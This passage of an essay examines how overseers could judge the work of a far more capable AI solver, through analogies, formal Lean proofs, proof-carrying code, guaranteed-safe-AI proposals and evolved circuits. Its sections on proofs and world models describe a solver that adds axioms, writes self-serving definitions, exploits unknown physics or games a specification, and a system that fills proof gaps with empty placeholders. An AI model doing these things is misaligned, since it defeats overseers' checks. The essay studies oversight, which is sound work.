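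Spiders were less likely to cross if one prey item had become two, three or four, or if two had become three, four or six. The effect was the same when the number fell. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey made no detectable difference, and neither did a change between three and four or between three and six. Cross and Jackson conclude that *Portia* treats one and two as separate numbers and anything larger as "many". But a spider might notice the difference between three and six without it affecting its decision to cross.

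Up to 21 minutes passed between the two views, so the spider apparently remembered something about the first. This ability is still far simpler than arithmetic. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, a review of such experiments, notes that an animal can respond to an unexpected quantity without having an abstract concept of number.

### How much of this is thinking

Cross and colleagues think *Portia* may be what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a Popperian creature, one that can reject a bad plan before acting on it. In Dennett's classification, a Skinnerian creature learns from the results of its actions. Humans are the main example of a Gregorian creature, which also thinks with tools such as language.

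Others are more cautious about inferring thought from flexible behaviour. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity*, point out that a simpler mechanism can often explain the same behaviour. One *Portia* species, for example, advances on a certain web-building spider while that spider is wrapping an insect. *Portia* may be tracking its prey's attention, or the wrapping movements may trigger its advance. However, they do not think the simpler explanation should be preferred automatically. They consider the more complex one a reasonable starting point for further tests, because *Portia* has varied prey and jumping spiders have relatively large brain regions for learning and memory.

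Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland go further in *Extended spider cognition* (2017) and argue that a web can be part of the spider's thinking. Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by Takeshi Watanabe on a spider that tightens its web when hungry. A tighter web carries the vibrations of small flies better, and hungry spiders go after small flies more readily than well-fed ones do. When Watanabe put well-fed spiders on webs that hungry spiders had built, the well-fed spiders responded to small flies as quickly as the hungry ones did. So what looked like a decision about which prey to chase depended partly on the tension of the threads.

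The usual objection to such arguments is that something can affect thinking without being part of it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa had already raised it against similar claims about people and their notebooks, saying that a mathematician's pencil helps with a calculation but does not think. Watanabe's results would be the same if the web were only an adjustable sense organ, so the experiment does not settle the dispute. For the analogy, it matters more that the web improves what the spider can detect. Comparing an overseer with instruments to a spider with only its brain would therefore be unfair to the spider.

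Some spiders have limited forms of several abilities that matter to oversight. They can choose a route in advance, remember a small number of prey, learn from a quick result and use a structure that extends their senses. As far as anyone knows, no spider has language, writing, deliberate comparison with a control, or any way to build up knowledge by teaching it to others. Many spiders can do less than *Portia*, so the spider in the analogy should not be assumed to have every ability reported in the literature.

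### When an analogy earns its conclusion

The strength of an argument from analogy depends on the relevance of the similarities and differences, not their number. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a test with two requirements. First, in the familiar case, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected, for example by cause and effect, to the feature being inferred in the new case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

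One of Bartha's examples is a drug discovery. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice hold their tails in an S shape, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed correctly that the compound, now called meperidine, would also relieve pain as morphine does. His argument was reasonable because the tail posture and the pain relief plausibly came from the same action on the nervous system. A similarity unrelated to pain relief, such as both drugs being white powders, would not have supported his guess.

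The spider argument compares two cases in which the solver is far more capable than the overseer. A spider can neither foresee nor judge a human's solutions, and the analogy extends this to humans overseeing a superhuman solver. To apply Bartha's test, we check whether the spider fails because of the gap in capability.

Comparing a human with a spider cannot answer this, because the two differ in almost everything. Cross and colleagues give estimates of 85 billion neurons for a human brain and only tens of thousands for spiders much larger than *Portia*. But humans also have tools and teaching that spiders lack, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters. The *Portia* populations in the Philippines are a better comparison, since they belong to the same species and presumably have very similar brains. They still differed in how they tackled the water tray, so a difference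 in problem solving need not come from a difference in general brainpower.

Chess is better evidence about foresight. Deep Blue's programmers had language, books and computers and still could not predict its moves, so the capability gap is very probably the cause of their failure. This part of the argument passes Bartha's test fairly easily, at least for problems with as many options as chess.

The part of the argument about judging is much weaker. Freivalds's test of a matrix product works however capable the solver is, and a human overseer can run it while a spider cannot. A difference like this can break the analogy. To repair the argument, its defenders would have to show that tests, instruments and questions stop working when the gap is large enough, which they could not do with facts about spiders.

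### Hanson and Barnett on arguing from analogy

The economist Robin Hanson objected to a similar way of arguing in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky had drawn on the evolution of human brains and criticised Hanson for relying on surface resemblances between AI and earlier economic changes. Hanson replied that everyone reasons about the future by ignoring some details and emphasising others, so the choice is which abstractions to use. Because new abstractions are easy to invent, he preferred those already tested on many well-understood cases, such as the theories economists use to explain growth and innovation.

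By this standard, "a much less capable mind cannot judge a more capable one's work" is a poor abstraction. Its clearest cases are animals, which are never asked to approve plans. By contrast, principal-agent theory in economics is well tested, and it covers people who delegate work to someone better informed. In a 2019 blog post about AI risk, Hanson said he knew of nothing in that literature to suggest that delegation problems become disastrous as agents get smarter.

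Principal-agent theory is a better starting point than animals, because it has been tested and applies to patients, shareholders and voters, who all have to judge people who know more than they do. But Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who reviewed the literature in 2020, pointed out that its models rarely include an agent much more intelligent than its principal. The models typically assume that the principal knows what actions are available to the agent, even if it cannot see which one the agent takes. The spider argument is about actions the principal has never thought of, so the theory has not been tested on the case in dispute.

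Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, makes a different complaint in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He accepts that analogies can explain an idea, but thinks people often use them in place of evidence and choose them selectively. Comparing AI with an invading alien species, for example, makes it sound dangerous before anyone has given a reason. It also leaves out known facts about AI systems, such as that people train them on human writing and deliberately shape their behaviour.

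The spider analogy is open to the same complaint. Dogs are much less capable than their owners at nearly everything, and most of them benefit from veterinary treatment they could never understand. Someone could use this to argue that people should simply trust a superintelligence, but that argument would be no better than the one about spiders. Neither comparison shows whether a particular AI system is trustworthy. Barnett's facts are at least about AI, but they do not settle the question either, because a system trained on human writing could still find solutions no human has written about.

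### Whether minds lie on one scale

All these comparisons assume that it makes sense to say how far one mind is above another. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, denies this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium. He argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has a measurement that ranks a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. If Kelly is right, species can't be ranked on Urban's staircase, and we can't say that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above spiders.

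*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, gives a more careful version of the objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Anyone who wants a single score must list the possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any scheme like this, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

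Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 for chemistry and 4 for understanding people's motives, while another scores 5 and 7. The first has the higher average, 6.5 to 6, if the two subjects count equally, but the second is ahead, by about 6.3 to 5.7, if understanding motives counts double. A third system that scored 10 and 8 would beat both under any weighting. So one mind can be more capable than another even if there is no single scale, provided that it is better at everything that matters to the comparison.

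The objection therefore refutes the single ranking of minds but not the whole argument, because a capability gap concerns one task at a time. A human is better than a spider at designing insecticide, even though the spider is better at reading vibrations in silk. Kelly rejects the ranking, but his own list of possible minds includes one whose logic "is not understandable to us", so he does not rule out solutions that people could not follow.

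Chilson and Schwitzgebel may give the overseer a new reason to worry. They call AI a strange intelligence because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours, and they think the stranger a mind is, the more easily we can miss what it is doing. Spiders and humans both have bodies, need food and try to stay alive, but an AI system need not share any of this, even if it has learned to talk like a person.

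The main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a program label a dog as a cat by changing the picture so slightly that people see no difference. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new program entirely on pictures altered and mislabelled in this way. Nearly all the labels would have looked wrong to a person, but the program went on to recognise unaltered pictures far better than chance. It had learned patterns that people cannot see and that help to distinguish the animals, whereas many people had taken such mislabelling as proof that a program had learned nothing real about dogs and cats.

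This example is a better model of the overseer's problem than the spider, because the solver is an AI and the overseers are people with computers. They could not have recognised the program's method by looking at its training pictures, but they could check its answers against photographs of known animals, and an experiment revealed the hidden patterns. However, testing on ordinary photographs would not have warned them that a tiny alteration could fool the program.

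### Possibility and likelihood

People who use the spider analogy can reply that they meant it to prove only what could happen, not what will. It does refute the claim that a weaker mind can always recognise a good solution once it sees one, since a single spider that doesn't recognise flypaper as a way to catch flies is a counterexample. Bartha allows this modest use, because he distinguishes analogies that make an idea worth investigating from those that make it probable.

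But the spider example shows only that some minds can be in this position. It leaves open whether humans with human tools can be. Examples involving people, such as the reader with the sketch of an air conditioner, are better evidence that they can, although that reader could have tested the machine.

A defender might add that even a small chance of enormous harm justifies precautions. That is a sensible general policy and a good reason to study the problem before anyone has to make such a decision, but it is less useful to an overseer judging a particular proposal. Anything a superintelligence offers, from a new organism to the combination of a safe, might have a hidden flaw, so that possibility alone gives the overseer no reason to refuse one and accept the other. The overseer needs to know how likely a flaw is to survive the checks available for that kind of solution. The spider analogy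 cannot provide an estimate, because a spider has almost no checks.

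## What a formal proof tells a reader who cannot follow it

A solver can write an argument in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. A reader who cannot follow the argument can still learn that it is valid, however clever the solver is. In November 2026, computers checked a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics this way, although nobody had read the proof from beginning to end.

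### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in such a language. Many mathematicians use Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to confirm that software works as intended. Mathematicians have always had to recheck their work, sometimes finding a tiny error just when a proof seemed complete. Lean does much of this checking for them, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

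Each step in a formal proof applies a fixed rule of logic to axioms, definitions or earlier steps. For example, if earlier lines establish that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, a rule allows the author to conclude that 12 is even. The program checks this step by comparing the symbols with the pattern in the rule, which takes no knowledge of what an even number is, and rejects the step if they don't fit.

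Lean also includes software that fills in routine steps, and AI models now write whole proofs. Neither has to be reliable, because a small piece of code called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects any invalid step.

The kernel itself could have a bug. Xena, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had at least one soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. Programmers have therefore written separate kernels in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

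A reader must also accept the axioms. Lean has three standard ones, which most mathematicians take for granted. One of them lets you choose an element from any nonempty collection. A dishonest solver could add the theorem itself as an axiom, so reviewers have Lean print every axiom the proof uses.

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but the reader still has to judge whether that theorem is what they wanted to know.

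### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It implies, for example, that a standard formula for estimating how many primes are below a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million. The actual number is about 37.6 billion.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI, but he published no paper explaining it. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. At ten seconds a line, someone reading 2,000 hours a year would take about 24 years to finish it.

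The next day Lean's developers and users declared full confidence in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. And several kernels had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, assuming ordinary set theory, never to accept a false proof. The kernels ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

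*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of the running times, kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One independent kernel took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. No checker found an invalid step, though an older version of one produced no result because it did not support a construction in the proof. Another hit its default step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit.

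Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it when computers had finished checking Alpöge's proof, which was far longer.

Understanding AI says Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. But a kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what it is meant to say. Fortunately, Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is only two lines long. It says that if the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another, equals 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

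Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis well before the proof existed, so the overseers already had a specification that the solver had no part in writing. They also used Lean's theory of zeta and L-functions to prove a classical theorem about primes, which is some evidence that the definitions behave as they should. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. A reader who trusts the kernels can ignore the supporting files.

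On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines and would take about five months at the same pace.

If cutting more than 99% of the proof had removed anything the argument needed, the check would have failed. Without such a check, a cut that large would normally be reckless. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the next day that six kernels had accepted the compact edition.

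### What mathematicians have understood since

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof when he released it. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) recounts that Claude worked faster than he could follow near the end, and that he had to catch up afterwards. He announced that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that he had been joking. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the real figure at 60,000.

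The outline is much easier to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first proves a limit on certain running totals over the primes. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would push such a total past the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry that pairs every zero to the left of ½, apart from the exceptions in the statement, with one to the right, so there are no other zeros on the left either.

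Most of the difficulty is in the first stage. One of its main ideas, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, is to build mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a simple version with whole numbers, the only multiple of 1,000 between −999 and 999 is 0. The proof applies something similar to objects built from elliptic curves and theta functions, which number theorists already knew well.

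Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps. By the end of November, two other accounts in ordinary mathematical language existed, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

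The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human version's (Computational Complexity, 2026). At 50 lines a page, the compact Lean proof would fill about 1,500 pages, so its ratio to these two accounts is close to one. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged many were.

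On 2 December, twelve days after the proof's release, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note titled *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. Holtz drew on the original Lean code, Sernau's shorter version and Rubinstein's guide. MeteoWeb describes the note as the logical core of the argument without the computational detail. In an afternoon, mathematicians could now study at least the main idea of a proof that had looked hopeless to read.

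In October, OpenAI had published a 49-page proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains why AI proofs are hard to read at first. A human author has usually spent months on failed approaches, and writes with the knowledge of which steps matter. Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the proof's penumbra.

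These cases suggest that people may eventually understand a solution that nobody can follow when it arrives, although the people who studied the Riemann proof were experts and had AI help. The chess win in 262 moves is different, because nobody has found a shorter account of why it works. Even a short account of a proof's main idea doesn't let a reader confirm every detail, so mathematicians still rely on the kernels for that.

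### When the statement is the hard part

Few results have a two-line specification that experts vetted in advance. Xena shows how easily even a short specification can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean may leave out "positive", which makes the statement false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

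Lean accepts this as a statement but would reject any proof of it, so the author would probably notice the mistake. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be true and trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers at once, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

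Other statements are too long to read quickly. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Reading those lines at ten seconds each would take two working days, and checking them would probably take far longer.

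Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense because a random error in the list of groups would almost certainly make the theorem false, so there would be no proof to find. The proof is much weaker evidence if the solver wrote the definitions and wanted them to be wrong in a way that suited it.

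Additional axioms cause a similar problem. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. The code compiles, but it takes three results from the literature as axioms. Root.cz notes that somebody must still confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

Avigad, Buzzard and other leading people in the field are optimistic about AI, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage if people did it badly. If later work builds on a flawed definition, every proof that uses it may be valid but about the wrong thing.

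### Proofs about software

The same technique applies to computer programs, because a program's behaviour follows from exact rules. It can take an enormous amount of work. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct took 20 person-years.

Suppose a solver delivers a software library with a proof that single-threaded programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could never establish this, because even a 64-byte input has about 10<sup>154</sup> possible values, and a tester can try hardly any of them.

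But the theorem doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. A library could satisfy it and still return a wrong answer, as long as it didn't crash. An overseer who asked whether the library was safe would get an answer to a much narrower question. That answer still matters, because attackers often exploit memory errors.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three networked systems whose developers had formally verified them. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the developers' assumptions about the rest of the system, but none in the protocols that were the main subject of the proofs. This suggests that a formal proof can be very reliable about what it covers, and that reviewers should look hardest at the specifications, tools and assumptions it depends on.

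### Whether a general test for harm is possible

Some researchers think mathematics rules out checking a superintelligence in this way. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

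Suppose there were a perfect test for harm. For any program that runs in isolation, and so cannot hurt anyone by itself, we could write a second program that runs the first and does something harmful if the first ever finishes. The second program harms people exactly when the first one halts, so testing the second for harm would reveal whether the first halts. Turing proved that no test can do this for every program, so a perfect test for harm cannot exist.

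The proof is valid, but an overseer doesn't need a test that works for every program. The overseer can require the solver to supply a proof of safety with its program, and reject the program if the proof is missing or fails. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. In their system, a computer would run a stranger's program only if the program came with a checkable proof that it followed the computer's safety rules. The stranger had to find the proof, which might be very hard.

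Some harmless programs may have no proof of safety, or none that the solver can find. The overseer will reject these programs and lose whatever good they would have done. A superintelligence under this rule would have to look for solutions it could prove safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the whole world. The point about the language is weak, since seL4 has been formally verified and is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program.

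Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of the busy beaver, the program that writes the most symbols before halting among all very simple programs of a given size. In 2016 they reported that nobody had yet proved whether about 40 of the five-state programs ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every program of that size and checked the result in Coq, another proof assistant. There is still no general method for deciding whether a program halts, but the collaborators could use different arguments for different programs.

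The point about the state of the world is much stronger, because the theorem treats harm as an instruction that the program either reaches or doesn't. Real programs have no instruction marked as harming humans. A proof of harmlessness would need an exact definition of harm and a description of how the program's outputs affect people, and computability theory provides neither.

### Guaranteed safe AI

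In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose an ambitious way to supply both. An AI system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

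An AI that controls an insulin pump would be a fairly simple case. The world model would describe how insulin, food and time change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of a dangerously low reading in any one day to stay below one in a million. The proof would have to cover every dose the AI might choose. If the model left out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, the proof would remain valid, but a patient who went for a run could still collapse.

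Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the description it starts from. Doctors could test and improve the description of an insulin pump. But a proof that a laboratory machine would never make anything dangerous would need a model of how the human body responds to any substance the machine could produce, which is far beyond present biology.

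Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a range of ways the body might respond, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when the two differ. Engineers already use similar precautions in aircraft. They help most with errors that people can imagine or that show up gradually.

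A superintelligence might also exploit a physical law that the model's builders did not know, by proposing a plan that was provably safe in the model but harmful in reality. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty about solvers that use rules their overseers have never discovered. The proof could be valid, so a better verifier would not find the problem.

Since 2024 the British research agency ARIA has funded related work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. The largest public advances, though, have been in proving things. The Riemann proof suggests that once people have an exact statement, AI can sometimes produce a very large proof of it. In 2024 critics could reasonably doubt that anyone would ever manage proofs that large, but that doubt is now hard to defend. Dickson's objection is unaffected, because the Riemann proof did not require a model of a patient or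 an economy.

This approach therefore looks most promising for systems with narrow jobs in surroundings people understand well. For a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals, the model and the specification might each be longer than the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem. If the solver had to write them too, the overseer would again have to judge its work by inspection.

### Relying on results that nobody grasps

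In the July essay *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) argues that a society should not settle for correct answers it cannot understand. He worries that the United States is cutting support for mathematicians just as machines begin to do mathematics. "A proof is a product," he writes. "Understanding is a capacity." People with that capacity can extend a result, trace a failure to its cause, or notice that a system has answered a different question from the one they asked.

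In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form others could use. Park says the proof became knowledge only because people had the training to understand it.

He also describes two attempts to translate this disproof into Lean. The first used an automated system, but Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that compiled but proved nothing. Another team completed the translation only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. Park concludes that formal verification uses up human expertise and cannot replace it.

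Part of this is now out of date. Four months later, Claude and Alpöge produced a proof that drew on a great deal of advanced number theory and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. AI systems now also write the missing libraries. But the placeholders are still a good example of what a reviewer needs to look for, and the reviewers who certified the Riemann proof confirmed that it contained no hidden assumptions.

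Park's other main example, from research on how AI systems work, is a small neural network trained to do modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers examined the network and found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, a method nobody had taught it. They could work this out only because they recognised the mathematics. They would have learned nothing about the method from a proof that the network always gave the right answer.

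Understanding a proof also lets people find things they did not know to ask about. Zamir and Williams noticed an unannounced theorem in OpenAI's paper on matrices because they could understand the paper. They would have missed the theorem if they had known only that a kernel had accepted the proof of the main result.

Park nevertheless wants more formal proof. He proposes that when an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences, its developers should have to provide the most important claims in a form that a machine can check. Independent experts could then test those claims without relying on the system's own explanation, which can be fluent and persuasive without being valid. He accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

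An overseer who followed this advice would need people who can spot a wrong definition in a statement much more than people who can read 17 million lines of argument. Park would probably reply that people learn to judge definitions by working through proofs. That seems plausible, since mathematicians often discover what a definition should say when a proof fails. We don't know whether reviewers could learn the same judgement if machines did all the proving, because everyone who checked the Riemann statement had learned by working through proofs.

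## Testing a solution that nobody understands

A proof about a medicine or a machine starts from a mathematical model of the world, and the model may be wrong. An overseer who runs a trial doesn't need the model, because they can measure what happens with the solution and compare it with what happens without it.

People tested treatments long before they could explain the results. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind split 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best, and one was fit for duty after six days. Nobody identified vitamin C until about 1930.

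A trial like Lind's needs a measurable outcome, and the trial itself must not cause the harm people are worried about. Its conditions also have to match later use in every respect that affects the result, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows which respects those are. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made voyages shorter by then, so few sailors were at sea long enough to get scurvy, and hardly anyone noticed that the juice no longer gave much protection. Members of later polar expeditions, which lasted longer, got scurvy.

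### Cells with no connection to the output

Some of the clearest experiments on this subject involve electronic circuits designed by evolutionary algorithms. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a chip that a computer could rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and had no clock. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone took a millisecond to repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

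The program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which set up the 100 cells differently. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then bred a new generation from the better circuits, with a few random changes. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about the 4,100th generation, the best one did it with no fault that Thompson could see. The experiment took two to three weeks.

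To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold the output of randomly chosen cells at a constant value and leave them that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson held one of them constant. He suggested that these cells might be influencing their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

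An engineer reviewing the wiring diagram would probably have deleted those cells as useless. Testing the real chip was more reliable than inspecting the design, but only for the conditions tested. The chip had stayed within 5°C of about 31°C while the circuit was evolving. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb, the output flickered during one of the tones. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the output flickered during the other. He also loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation performed almost perfectly there, and after 100 more generations the program had restored perfect performance.

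Investigators later partly explained how the circuit worked. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, say its timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance. The mysterious cells lay beside or along the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and apparently adjusted the delays slightly. Investigators never established exactly how the circuit measured the length of a wave, but they did find that every high half of the input wave forced the whole circuit back into the same fixed state, so it was very unlikely to develop a fault after months of normal operation. Thompson's program had tested each circuit for five seconds at a time, so it could not have ruled out such a fault. A partial explanation can therefore answer a question that would take too long to answer by testing.

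### The oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell also describe the experiment behind Yudkowsky's example of the evolved radio. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. He gave the program ten transistors, a set of programmable switches to join them and a target of 25 kHz. Transistors joined at random hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target.

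Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency kept changing. They seem to have worked as radio receivers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Layzell's specification had rewarded something other than what he wanted, and he discovered this fault by measuring the circuits in a different way.

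Even the real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after Layzell reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if he set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, he had found circuits that used the oscilloscope itself as a path to zero volts and failed when he disconnected it. When he replaced the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

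The radio has become a popular story about superintelligence. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* predicts that people will be in the position of Bird and Layzell, puzzled about where the signal comes from. But Bird and Layzell did find the source. The magazine also says the circuit produced a reliable sine wave, whereas the researchers report that the signal fluctuated rapidly, which is how they noticed something was wrong. A much more capable solver might have produced a steadier signal, and they might then have discovered its source only when somebody switched off the other computers.

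### Chips that look random

Engineers now use similar searches to design chips that are then manufactured. Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published one method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. They represented part of a wireless chip as a grid of up to 25 by 25 pixels, each in one of two states. A 25-by-25 grid has about 10<sup>188</sup> possible patterns.

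According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, the researchers trained neural networks to predict how a pattern would handle radio signals. They generated 4,000 random patterns, selected those whose predicted behaviour was closest to what they wanted, altered these to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. Designing a chip 300 micrometres square took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

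The researchers had some of the chips made, and the chips performed about as well as the networks had predicted. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (Wireless Design Online, *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design*, 2025). He also said that the AI sometimes produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct. Good and bad designs can both look random, so simulation and measurement are the obvious ways to tell them apart.

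*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) reports a newer case. Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wrote a program that starts with a simple shape such as a spiral and adds or removes pixels of metal in up to seven layers. It simulates the circuit after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. Tower Semiconductor has made the chips using its standard process. One is a power amplifier that is smaller than a grain of rice and more than 30% efficient. Chenna's supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed chips of this kind for nearly 30 years and says he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his.

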